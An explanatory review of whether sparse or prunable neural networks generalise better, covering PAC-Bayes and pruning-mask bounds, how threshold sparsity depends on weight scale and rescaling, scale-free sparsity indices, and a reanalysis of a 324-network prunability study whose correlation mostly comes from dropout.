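With this method, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that counting weights is a poor measure of description length because a model with billions of weights trained on only a few examples must have a short description, yet its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank. The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher.

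### Bounds that reward sparsity by design

Whether a PAC-Bayes bound is smaller for sparse networks depends on the theorist's choice of prior. *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (2022) studies "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that can train to the accuracy of the full network. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior, the bound got larger as the subnetwork became sparser. The paper therefore switches to a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise a bell-shaped distribution. Under that prior, only the surviving weights add to the bound through their noise and their distance from their starting values. The preference for sparse networks came from the prior, and a prior that favoured low-rank weight matrices would create a preference for low rank in the same way.

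One way to choose a prior is to fit it to part of the training data. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) does this for the probability of pruning each weight. The gap is small if those probabilities barely change when the rest of the data is added. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues objected in 2022 that bounds of this type explain little, because they don't constrain what the network learned while the prior was being fitted. In their tests, simply evaluating the prior network on the remaining data gave guarantees about as good as earlier data-dependent bounds.

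Other theorists have linked generalisation bounds directly to pruning. In *Generalization Bounds for Magnitude Based Pruning*, Guha, Dubey and Huo combine random matrix theory with observations about how trained weights are distributed. They report that their bounds capture the link between sparsity and generalisation better than earlier ones. Kuhn and colleagues motivate their prunability measure with a PAC-Bayes bound, which they concede is vacuous for many large networks.

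### The information in a pruning mask

The counting bound charges for the positions of the surviving weights as if training could have produced any pattern. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, charge only for what the pattern reveals about the training data. They call the pattern of zeros a mask and define an effective parameter count, which is roughly

p_eff ≈ I(mask; data) + number of surviving weights.

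The first term is the mutual information between mask and data, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for a mask chosen at random before training, but it can be large for a mask made by pruning the trained full network, because that mask was learned from the data.

For networks with finitely many weight settings, Kumar and colleagues replace the second term with the logarithm of the number of settings that the mask allows. In the million-weight example with 10,000 weights remaining, this is 80,000 bits for a mask chosen in advance and up to 161,000 bits for one found by training. Two equally sparse networks can therefore differ in effective size by a factor of two, and the factor grows as sparsity increases.

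Kumar and colleagues do not conclude that a low effective count is better. They build on the "law of robustness" of Bubeck and Sellke, which concerns networks that fit noisy training data more closely than the true pattern would allow. Such a network has to bend its output to match the noise. The law sets a minimum on its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output changes as its input changes. With masks, the minimum is of order

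ε √(nq / p_eff),

where q is the number of input values and ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level. A small p_eff forces the output to change abruptly. A large one permits a smooth function, though it does not ensure one.

Having fewer effective parameters lowers the counting bound's upper limit on the gap between training and test error, but under the law of robustness it also makes it impossible to fit noisy data smoothly. The two results are compatible because they limit different quantities, the gap and the network's steepness. Neither determines the test error, so the theory as a whole does not favour the sparser of two networks.

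The same argument may explain why researchers can usually find sparse subnetworks that train well only after training the full network. Methods that prune before training perform much worse and barely beat random pruning. *No Free Prune* argues that a mask chosen before training carries little information about the data, so the network's effective parameter count is close to the number of weights it keeps.

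To test this, Kumar and colleagues measured how much noisy training data a pruned network could memorise. They used small networks on artificial data, corrupted Fashion-MNIST pictures and noisy CIFAR-10. At equal sparsity, networks with masks from repeated training and pruning memorised more than networks pruned before training. This fits the theory, but memorisation is only a stand-in for mutual information, which is impractical to compute except in tiny networks. Networks with masks found by training might also memorise more because they are easier to train. The theorem requires networks that fit noise, and Kumar and colleagues point out that it does not cover large language models that see each piece of text only once.

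### Bounds for sparse weights found by training

Nong and Ledent derive bounds that apply to sparse weights without any quantisation. They assume independent training examples, inputs of limited size, and activation functions that map zero to zero and cannot change too steeply. They measure the gap with a margin-based loss, which penalises a network for wrong answers and also for right answers that win by less than a margin γ. For a network with L layers and weight tables A₁ to A_L, their result for exact zeros is that the gap is at most of order

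√((L/n) × total number of non-zero weights),

plus smaller terms. The bound holds for all networks at once, so it covers a pattern of zeros that training discovered. The cost of naming the positions is still there, inside logarithmic factors that the formula leaves out.

Older bounds of this type count every weight, including those that are zero. For a five-layer network with 10,000 non-zero weights out of a million and 50,000 training examples, the new formula gives 1 and the older one gives 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even the new value doesn't guarantee that the network generalises.

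Trained networks usually have many small weights and few exact zeros. For these, Nong and Ledent measure each layer by

‖A‖ₚ = (Σ |aᵢⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p between 0 and 1.

The choice of p controls how much a small weight counts in the sum. A weight of 0.001 contributes 0.001 when p = 1, about 0.03 when p = 0.5, and 0.5 when p = 0.1. As p approaches zero, every non-zero weight contributes 1, and the sum becomes a plain count. The proof splits each layer into a few large weights, which it counts, and many small ones, whose total size it limits. If all layers use the same p, the main term of the bound is of order

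√(L/n) · γ^(−p/(p+2)) · (Σₗ [R Wₗ ‖Aₗ‖ₚ Sₗ]^(2p/(3p+2)))^((3p+2)/(2p+4)).

Here R is the size of the largest input, Wₗ depends on the widths of the layers, and Sₗ is the product of the greatest factors by which the other layers can stretch their inputs. Sₗ can make the bound very large in deep networks. A smaller p reduces the effect of Sₗ but increases the contribution of small weights. The user can pick the best p for each layer after training.

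Nong and Ledent say that sparsity is only one route to a small bound, and they compare their bound with an earlier one based on rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table with non-zero weights only on the diagonal, their complexity term grows with 1,000 and the rank-based one with 1,000,000. For a rank-one table with no zeros, the figures are reversed.

Nong and Ledent tested the bounds on CIFAR-10 with networks of three convolutional and five fully connected layers, trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights. Their bounds were much tighter than a bound that counts every parameter, and grew more slowly as the layers became wider. However, the comparison omitted logarithmic factors, and the penalty had produced the kind of weights that suit a sparsity-based bound. The experiment also compared only the bounds, not the test errors of sparser and denser networks. They acknowledge that their bounds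 remain vacuous for large, deep networks.

### Sparsity built into the architecture

In a convolutional network, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image. The designer fixes these sparse connections before training, so they don't depend on the training examples. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this type of sparsity improves generalisation. It studies networks with one hidden layer that apply the same weights to every patch and average the results.

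Their argument starts from the stability of gradient descent. With step size η, training cannot settle where the error surface curves too sharply, so they consider networks whose largest Hessian eigenvalue (the steepest curvature in any direction) is at most 2/η. They prove that this condition limits a weighted sum of the neurons' sizes. Neurons that respond to many patches get large weights, which keeps them small, but a neuron that responds to very few patches gets almost no weight, so it can grow large and memorise individual examples.

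Whether sparse connections help therefore depends on the patches. Liang and colleagues first consider inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. When the patches are small compared with the whole input, they cluster together, and it is hard for a neuron to separate one from the rest. The generalisation gap then shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of training examples, so halving the gap takes about 64 times as much data. For fully connected networks on the same inputs, the stability condition gives no useful guarantee.

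They also prove that the guarantee can fail when each training example with a non-zero label contains a patch of the maximum length that occurs nowhere else in the data. In that case, a network with at most one neuron per example can fit every label perfectly, even random labels, and still meet the stability condition.

A toy example shows that the number of connections does not determine whether a sparse network is guaranteed to generalise. The input consists of three numbers that form a point on a sphere, with two zeros after each, giving nine values. Each neuron reads three of the nine. If those three are neighbours, every patch contains one number and two zeros, and the stability condition constrains the network. If neurons instead read every third value, one patch contains all three numbers, and a neuron can pick out a single example.

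Real photographs seem to resemble the favourable case. Liang and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 pictures into 3 × 3-pixel patches, each with 27 colour values, and found that three directions accounted for 90% of the variation among patches, compared with more than a hundred for whole pictures. They also trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one of the same width on pictures with noisy labels. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional one mostly did not, and its error was closer to the minimum set by the noise. The convolutional network also reused its weights across patches, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparse connections. It offers even less support for pruning, which removes connections after training and chooses them in a way that depends on the training data.

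## How is sparsity measured in a trained network?

A network trained in the ordinary way, without pruning, has almost no exact zeros, so researchers count the weights that come close. Threshold sparsity, written S(ε), is the share of weights whose absolute value falls below a chosen cut-off ε:

S(ε) = (number of weights with |w| < ε) / (number of weights).

If a network's weights are 0.3, −0.004, 0.02 and 0.0007, then S(0.01) is 50% and S(0.001) is 25%.

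### Why training leaves almost no exact zeros

Each step of gradient descent adds some number to a weight, and nothing makes the result exactly zero. Weight decay shrinks the weight toward zero without reaching it.

An L1 penalty often puts the minimum of the loss at a point where many weights are exactly zero, but plain gradient steps jump over that point. Suppose the penalty moves a weight 0.01 towards zero at every step and nothing else acts on it. Starting from 0.034, the weight goes to 0.024, 0.014, 0.004 and −0.006, then alternates between the last two values until training stops. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, shows that gradient training fails to produce sparse solutions even for a linear model with an L1 penalty, and that a stronger penalty can leave larger weights. In the example, doubling the penalty makes the weight alternate between 0.014 and −0.006, so whether its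 magnitude is below 0.01 depends on the step at which training stops.

Anyone who trains with an L1 penalty and SGD needs a separate thresholding step to get exact zeros, as *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations* (2017) points out. Starting from a sparse network doesn't help. In *A Bregman Learning Framework for Sparse Neural Networks* (2021), ordinary SGD immediately destroyed the sparsity of a network that began with 1% of its weights non-zero. Getting exact zeros during training requires a method designed to produce them, such as the trainable gates in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017), which can set a weight to exactly zero.

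### How the share depends on the cut-off

Counts at more cut-offs for the two clothing classifiers that Ruijs and colleagues trained show how S(ε) grows.

| Cut-off ε | S(ε), VGG16 variant | S(ε), GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 0.37% | 0.21% |
| 0.0005 | 1.81% | 1.01% |
| 0.001 | 3.59% | 2.01% |
| 0.005 | 17.83% | 10.04% |

The share of weights with magnitude below the cut-off ε, S(ε), grows almost exactly in proportion to ε. Any smooth distribution of weights behaves this way near zero, with S(ε) ≈ 2εp(0), where p(0) is the density of weights at zero. Ruijs and colleagues describe an elbow in the curve at about 0.001, but the growth rate does not change there, and proportional growth looks like an elbow whenever the cut-offs are spaced logarithmically. So these networks have no distinct group of near-zero weights that a choice of ε could separate from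 the rest.

They also have hardly any exact zeros. The VGG16 variant has 334,634 weights below 0.0001 in magnitude. If the count were proportional to the threshold, about 33,500 would be below 0.00001. The actual count is 34,427, so at most perhaps a thousand of the 90 million weights are exactly zero.

For weights that follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ,

S(ε) = 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

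where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With ε = 0.01, S is about 16% when σ is 0.05 and about 38% when σ is 0.02. Multiplying every weight by 0.4 is enough to get from the first figure to the second. In a network of L layers with no biases (constants added to a neuron's input sum) and with ReLU units (neurons that replace negative values with zero), this multiplies every output by 0.4^L. The largest output stays the largest, so the network puts every picture in the same class as before. Its measured sparsity has more than doubled and its test error hasn't moved. More weight decay can make a network look sparser in the same way.

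Normal distributions with standard deviations of about 0.022 and 0.040 reproduce the table's figures of 17.8% and 10.0% below 0.005. The whole gap between the two classifiers at that threshold could therefore come from the scale of their weights. Ruijs and colleagues instead interpret it as a difference in how efficiently the networks use their weights.

The scale of the weights can also depend on the network's design, before any training. One common scheme draws a neuron's starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is its number of inputs. In the later convolutional layers of the standard VGG16, n is 4,608 and the standard deviation is 0.021, so about 19% of the weights would be below 0.005 in magnitude before training. A count of small weights in a trained network therefore means little without the same count for the untrained network.

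### Different weights, same function

Uniform shrinkage at least changes the size of the outputs. Other changes of scale leave the outputs exactly as they were. Take a ReLU unit with one incoming weight of 0.005, one outgoing weight of 4 and no bias. For an input x, it contributes

4 × max(0, 0.005x) = 0.02 × max(0, x).

Changing the unit's weights from 0.005 and 4 to 0.05 and 0.4 leaves its contribution the same, since 4 × max(0, 0.005x) and 0.4 × max(0, 0.05x) both equal 0.02 × max(0, x). Only the first pair includes a weight below 0.01. That weight still matters, because deleting it removes the unit's entire contribution, just as deleting the 4 would.

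ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this symmetry formally. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that multiplying each layer by its own factor also leaves the function unchanged, as long as the factors multiply to one.

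The symmetry allows a threshold count to take almost any value. In a digit-reading network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer and 10 outputs, each hidden neuron has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. A small enough c makes all the incoming weights smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, so S(0.01) is at least 98.7%. If none of them is exactly zero, a large enough c raises them all above 0.01, and S(0.01) is then at most 1.3%. Both versions give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error and generalisation gap. S(ε) can therefore predict generalisation only among networks whose training has fixed the scale of the weights in a comparable way.

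In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) tested how rescaling affects magnitude pruning. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet, then multiplied the weights into randomly chosen channels by 1, 128 or 4,096 and divided the next layer's weights to compensate. They then pruned by magnitude, returned the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and retrained. With 80% of the weights pruned, the network reached 66.5% accuracy without the rescaling and 15.8% with it. At 10% or 20% pruning, the rescaling made almost no difference.

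Ordinary training is unlikely to produce rescaling factors as extreme as 4,096. Without the rescaling, magnitude pruning did about as well as a method Gonon and colleagues designed to be unaffected by rescaling, which reached 66.0% at the same sparsity. In a normally trained network, a weight's size evidently carries some information about its importance. That information comes from the training, because weights of different sizes can compute the same function.

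### Layers followed by normalisation

Many networks normalise the sums that enter their neurons. Batch normalisation subtracts a sum's average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Dividing all of a neuron's incoming weights by ten also divides that standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels and no other weight has to grow to compensate. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, dividing them all by ten raises S(0.01) from 16% to 95% without changing the function the network computes.

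Van Laarhoven (2017) explains in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that other kinds of normalisation have the same effect. Layer normalisation, however, requires one common factor for the whole layer. The cancellation also works only if a small constant in the formula is negligible, as *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) explains.

In these layers, the training recipe sets the scale of the weights. Gradient noise makes them grow and weight decay makes them shrink. In a simple model of this balance, van Laarhoven finds that under SGD the weights settle at a size roughly proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. Doubling η and halving λ makes the weights about 1.4 times as large, which lowers S(0.01) from 16% to 11%. But each update stays the same size relative to the weights, so training should arrive at the same function.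 In experiments on CIFAR-10, test error was roughly constant across such pairs of settings.

The VGG16 variant in the table above uses batch normalisation, so for the layers it covers, a cut-off of 0.005 has no fixed meaning.

### Relative thresholds and rankings

One way to remove the effect of scale is to measure each weight relative to its own layer, for instance by counting the weights with a magnitude below 0.2 of the layer's standard deviation. In a normally distributed layer, about 16% of weights fall below this threshold at any scale, and the percentage changes only if the shape of the distribution changes.

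Rescaling single neurons does change that shape. For example, shrinking the incoming weights of half of a layer's neurons tenfold and compensating in the next layer raises the share below 0.2 standard deviations from 16% to 48% without changing the function. Gonon and colleagues define a normalised form of a network in which every hidden neuron's incoming weights have a total size of one. Rescaling would not affect thresholds applied to that form, but they would not distinguish a neuron that barely affects the output from a vital one, since the incoming weights of both would look equally large.

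Ranking the weights avoids having to choose ε. A global ranking orders all the weights in the network together, which amounts to applying the same absolute cut-off to every layer. When layers differ in scale, this can remove nearly all of a layer whose weights are relatively small. For example, if one layer has a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and another has 10,000 weights with a standard deviation of 0.005, a cut-off of 0.01 removes 39% of the weights overall but 95% of those in the smaller layer.

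Something similar probably happened when Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, in *What Makes a Good Prune?*, used a global ranking to prune MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. Their method for choosing how much to prune worked on two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, but performed very poorly on MobileNetV2. They attribute this to layers of very small weights, which a global cut-off deletes entirely.

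Ranking within each layer prevents this, but removes the same share from every layer, even though some layers seem able to spare more weights than others. In *Sparsified Model Zoo Twins*, Honegger, Schürholt and Borth (2023) sparsified large populations of small image networks, partly with a method that learns a noise level for every weight and removes the noisiest ones. Larger layers consistently lost a larger share of their weights, which a single figure for the whole network doesn't show. Ranking also only determines which weights to delete. The experimenter still decides how many, so the ranking doesn't measure how sparse the network was.

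### Scale-free indices

A different approach is to measure how unequal the weights are. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compare fifteen measures, including these three, for N weights:

- Hoyer = (√N − Σ|w| / √(Σw²)) / (√N − 1)
- Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|w₍ₖ₎| / Σ|w|) × (N − k + ½)/N, with the weights ordered from smallest to largest absolute value
- Kurtosis = N Σw⁴ / (Σw²)², in its usual form for weights that average zero (Hurley and Rickard leave out the factor N).

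Multiplying every weight by the same number changes none of them. The table gives their values for four large sets of weights.

| Weights | S(0.01) | Hoyer | Gini | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve, σ = 0.05 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Bell curve, σ = 0.02 | 38% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 3 |
| 90% zeros, the rest a bell curve with σ = 0.05 | 92% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 30 |
| Every weight 0.005 or −0.005 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

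The indices do not change when all weights shrink by the same factor, and they respond strongly to real zeros. They differ most from the threshold count in the last row, where all the weights are equally small. With a cut-off of 0.01, the threshold count treats these weights as completely sparse, whereas the indices give them the lowest possible sparsity.

Hurley and Rickard judge the measures by six criteria, four of them taken from the study of unequal wealth. Moving some magnitude from a large weight to a smaller one should lower sparsity, as should increasing every magnitude by the same amount. Making one weight enormous or adding zeros should raise it, and rescaling or duplicating the whole list should leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Hoyer fails on duplication, but this failure matters little for long lists. The threshold count meets only the criterion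 about adding zeros.

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes another index that meets all six, the PQ Index, and tracks it over repeated rounds of pruning and retraining. Measured on the remaining weights, the index typically falls at first, as pruning removes the small weights and leaves the rest more equal in size. It then rises as retraining shrinks some of those weights, and falls again when the network collapses. A low value alone therefore doesn't show whether a network still works or has collapsed. The index is also undefined when every weight is zero. Diao and colleagues note that such a network is sparse if one counts the weights that matter, but dense if one looks at how evenly size is spread.

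Some evidence suggests that networks with more unequal weights tolerate more pruning. Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist trained ten copies each of three architectures on CIFAR-10 and found average kurtoses of 8.53, 4.82 and 3.79. The architectures with higher kurtosis also tolerated more pruning, though three architectures would fall into that order by chance one time in six. A more informative result comes from VGG11, where removing the smallest 70% of the weights left a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original weights. Those 70% therefore held only about 2% of the sum of squared weights. In a normal distribution, they would hold about 22%.

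The indices are "scale-free" only in the sense that multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves them unchanged. The Gini index is 0.50 for the ReLU unit with weights 0.005 and 4, but 0.39 for the equivalent unit with weights 0.05 and 0.4. The indices also don't depend on the weights' positions, so shuffling every weight in a network would wreck its function without changing any of the three values.

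### Deleting the weights and measuring the loss

The direct way to find out whether small weights matter is to set them to zero and measure the loss again. Prunability, which Kuhn and colleagues propose, is a test of this kind. Rescaling the network doesn't change the result for a given set of connections, but it can change which connections are removed if the experimenter selects them by size.

Scores based on function avoid this problem. Making a weight ten times as large, with the usual compensation, makes the curvature a hundred times smaller, so the Optimal Brain Damage saliency (half the curvature times the weight squared) stays the same. Gonon and colleagues prove this in general, but found that the saliency can change under rescaling when a common shortcut is used to estimate the curvature. Their own score needs no data. For a given weight, it takes every path from input to output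 that uses the weight, multiplies the weights along each path, and adds up the absolute values of the products. In the ReLU example, both weights score 0.02 in either version of the network. Because the score uses absolute values, it can overrate a weight whose paths cancel each other out. For whole neurons, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) multiplies the variance of a neuron's output by the squared size of its outgoing weights, and proves that rescaling cannot change how the neurons rank.

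Scores and tests for single weights are a poor guide to the effect of removing many weights at once, which also depends on how the inputs vary together and on the signs of the weights. Suppose a linear neuron has 1,000 weights of 0.005, its current output is correct, and the loss is the squared error. If every input equals 1, deleting one weight shifts the output by 0.005 and raises the loss by 0.000025. Deleting all the weights shifts the output by 5 and raises the loss by 25, which is 1,000 times the sum of the separate increases. If the inputs instead vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, deleting all the weights raises the loss by 0.025 on average, which equals the sum of the separate average increases. If every input equals 1 but half the weights are −0.005, deleting them all leaves the output and the loss unchanged.

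For this reason, Gonon and colleagues note that pruning methods should in principle recompute every score after each deletion, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. Testing the whole set at once captures the interactions within that set, but doesn't show the effect of removing other sets of the same size. A poor result may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong weights, as when magnitude pruning removed an essential weight from Hassibi and Stork's XOR network.

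The result also depends on the data, because a weight that matters only for a rare kind of input looks useless if the test examples include no inputs of that kind. If the network is retrained before the measurement, the result shows whether it can learn to manage without the weights, rather than whether it was using them.

### What a report of sparsity must state

A paper that reports sparsity should also report the threshold ε and how it was chosen. One value of ε is not enough, because a different value can reverse a comparison between networks whose weights have different distributions. Plotting sparsity over several values of ε, for both the trained and the untrained network, takes almost no extra work.

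Readers need to know which layers are followed by a normalisation step, and whether the researchers divided the weights by the scale of their layer or neuron before measuring sparsity.

Studies differ in which layers and parameters they include. Gonon and colleagues pruned the convolutional layers and the final layer, while Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist also included biases. Ruijs and colleagues' counts for the VGG16 variant total 90,315,218, which is its 90,312,274 trainable parameters plus 2,944 that gradient descent does not train. The extra parameters are too few to matter there, but giving separate figures for each layer would make a large difference.

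Storing weights at lower numerical precision can raise measured sparsity without any pruning, because rounding turns small weights into zeros. For example, if weights follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a largest value of 0.25, rounding them to evenly spaced 8-bit values turns about 1.6% of them into exact zeros, and rounding to 4 bits turns about 28% into zeros.

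Researchers should measure the loss after zeroing the counted weights in the same network, without retraining, on both training and test data. If they also retrain the pruned network, they need to give the unpruned network the same extra training, as Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist did with one extra epoch (a full pass through the training data).

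## Do the more prunable of many trained networks generalise better?

Kuhn and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim that sparser networks generalise better. They trained 324 image classifiers, measured what fraction of its weights each one needed, and compared that fraction with the generalisation gap. The networks that needed the smallest fraction usually had the smallest gaps. However, most of this correlation seems to come from one training setting, dropout. Among networks that differed in other ways, the correlation was weak or absent.

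### How prunability is computed

Prunability is the smallest fraction k for which

L(fₖ) ≤ (1 + β) L(f),

where f is the trained network, fₖ is the same network with all but a fraction k of its weights set to zero, L is the training loss and β is the tolerance. Kuhn and colleagues set β to 0.1 and found that the exact choice made little difference. If a network has a training loss of 0.020, the limit is 0.022. If the loss is 0.0215 with 30% of the weights and 0.0230 with 28%, its prunability is 0.30.

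The search starts with only the largest 2% of the weights and restores more until the loss falls within the limit. It tries up to 50 fractions, so the result is accurate to about two percentage points. A second version removes weights at random.

Their theoretical motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound for the random version. With m training examples, c candidate fractions and a probability δ that the bound fails, the expected gap is at most

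√((k‖w‖²/2 + ln(m/δ) + ln c) / (2(m − 1))),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For two networks with the same ‖w‖², the bound is lower for the one that needs the smaller fraction. But the bound does not cover magnitude pruning, and it applies to networks with random noise added to their surviving weights. Prunability also leaves out ‖w‖², which can differ greatly between networks. Kuhn and colleagues accordingly present the experiment, not the bound, as their main contribution.

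### The 324 networks

All the networks were convolutional, used batch normalisation and learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. Kuhn and colleagues trained two copies, from different random starting weights, for every combination of these settings:

- width: 192, 288 or 384 channels per layer
- depth: two, three or four blocks of three layers
- dropout rate: 0, 0.2 or 0.5
- weight decay: 0, 0.001 or 0.005
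- data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and shifting the training pictures): on or off.

They trained every network for 380 epochs rather than to a fixed training loss, so some networks might have had small gaps only because they fitted the training data poorly. But the final training loss had almost no correlation with the gap, so differences in fit probably do not explain the result. The correlations below are with the gap, not with test error.

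### How to score a measure of generalisation

The scoring methods come from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, who compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Their basic score is Kendall's τ, which depends only on how a measure ranks the networks:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

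A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.65 means about 82% of pairs are in the right order.

A measure can have a high τ without capturing anything about why networks generalise. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth and is random among networks of equal depth. It would have a τ of 0.36 in their collection, because deeper networks tended to have smaller gaps. They also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or dropout rate), then average the values for each hyperparameter and across hyperparameters. The depth-based measure would have an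 average of only 0.11.

Jiang and colleagues also use conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, they record which has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger generalisation gap. They then calculate the mutual information between these two comparisons, given certain hyperparameters of both networks. A measure that only reflects the dropout rate should add no information once the dropout rates are known. The researchers scale the result from 0 to 1, repeat the calculation for every choice of up to two hyperparameters, and take the lowest value as the score. They cannot condition on all the hyperparameters at once, because that would leave no uncertainty about which gap is larger. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order scores as well as one that ranks them correctly.

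### The overall result

Kuhn and colleagues compared prunability with several rivals:

- Normalised margins summarise how far the training examples lie from the boundaries between classes, at several layers of the network.
- Summed training loss adds up the loss over all epochs. Networks with a higher sum, which fitted the data more slowly, tended to have smaller gaps.
- Random perturbation is based on how much noise, scaled to the size of each weight, a network can take before its training loss rises by 10%.
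- The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average τ, one hyperparameter varied | Conditional mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised margins | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.176 |
| Summed training loss (sign reversed) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Best single margin statistic | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.074 |
| Prunability, random pruning | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.038 |
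| Random perturbation | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.023 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.61 | −0.11 | 0.061 |

Over all pairs, prunability predicts generalisation well, clearly better than random perturbation and nearly as well as the summed training loss. Normalised margins score higher, but that measure combines many statistics in a regression fitted to the generalisation gaps of trained networks. The best single margin statistic does about as well as prunability.

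The other two columns are less favourable to prunability. When only one hyperparameter varies, its average τ is 0.22 and its lead over random perturbation nearly disappears. Its conditional mutual information is 0.032, about what a measure would have if it ordered 61% of pairs correctly and either network in a pair were equally likely to have the larger gap. The figure for normalised margins corresponds to about 74%. Kuhn and colleagues infer that prunability is less likely than the margin measures to have a direct causal link with generalisation.

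### Where the correlation comes from

The average of 0.22 combines very uneven results. The next table breaks it down by hyperparameter and adds the number of weights kept, discussed below.

| Hyperparameter varied | Fraction kept (prunability) | Number kept | Normalised margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Depth | 0.23 | −0.38 | 0.58 |
| Width | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
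| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| All pairs | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Prunability tracks the generalisation gap closely only when the dropout rate changes. For the other four hyperparameters, its average τ is about 0.10, so it orders roughly 55% of pairs correctly.

Dropout alone could produce an overall τ as high as 0.65. In this grid, 67% of all pairs differ in their dropout rate. If more dropout always meant a smaller gap, ranking the networks by dropout rate alone, with ties broken at random, would give a τ of about 0.67. The real effect of dropout was surely less regular, and Kuhn and colleagues do not report how well the dropout rate predicts the gap. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which had a similar design, ranking by dropout rate scored 0.97 among networks that were otherwise alike.

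The comparisons between dropout rates cannot show whether prunability matters in its own right. Dropout trains a network to work with some of its neurons missing, so it could both make the network easier to prune and narrow the generalisation gap, without either effect causing the other. Jiang and colleagues warn about this case, in which one hyperparameter affects both the measure and the gap.

The Frobenius norm's correlation with the generalisation gap is almost as strong as prunability's but in the opposite direction (τ = −0.61), so networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps. Few people would conclude from this that large weights help a network generalise. Kuhn and colleagues trace most of this correlation to dropout too, since the norm's τ is −0.80 when only the dropout rate varies.

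The results for depth and width are probably not just chance. If prunability were unrelated to the gap, its average τ over the 108 groups of three networks would typically land within about 0.06 of zero. Depth, at 0.23, and width, at 0.16, are well outside that range. (Kuhn and colleagues give standard errors about a hundred times smaller, apparently because they divided by the number of groups once too often.)

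Still, simpler rules do nearly as well or better. The total number of weights, which rises with both depth and width, has a τ of −0.42 when only depth varies and −0.09 when only width does. Predicting that the deeper network has the smaller gap therefore scores 0.42, nearly twice prunability's 0.23. Predicting that the wider network has the smaller gap scores 0.09. Prunability does somewhat better than that when only width varies, and better than any other measure in the study.

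Even a good measure should have a somewhat lower average τ in controlled comparisons than over all pairs. Networks that differ in only one hyperparameter often have similar generalisation gaps, so a little noise can reverse their order. Jiang and colleagues checked this with an artificial measure, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its τ was 0.71 over all pairs and 0.49 in controlled comparisons. The τ for prunability falls much further, from 0.65 to 0.22, so such noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

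Noise may better explain the results for augmentation and weight decay. None of the measures that Kuhn and colleagues tested scored above 0.12 for augmentation or 0.09 for weight decay, so those differences in the generalisation gap may have been too erratic for any measure to predict. If so, the near-zero scores are not evidence for or against prunability.

### The fraction kept and the number kept

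A network that needs a small fraction of its weights may still need a large number of them. The layer sizes that Kuhn and colleagues give imply about 480,000 weights in their smallest networks and about 5.2 million in their largest. One of the smallest would keep about 192,000 weights if it needed 40% of them, while one of the largest would keep about a million if it needed only 20%.

When networks differ only in dropout, augmentation or weight decay, they have the same total number of weights, so the fraction of weights kept and the number kept rank them identically. The rankings differ when depth or width changes, and there the number kept predicts generalisation in the wrong direction. Its τ over all pairs is 0.04.

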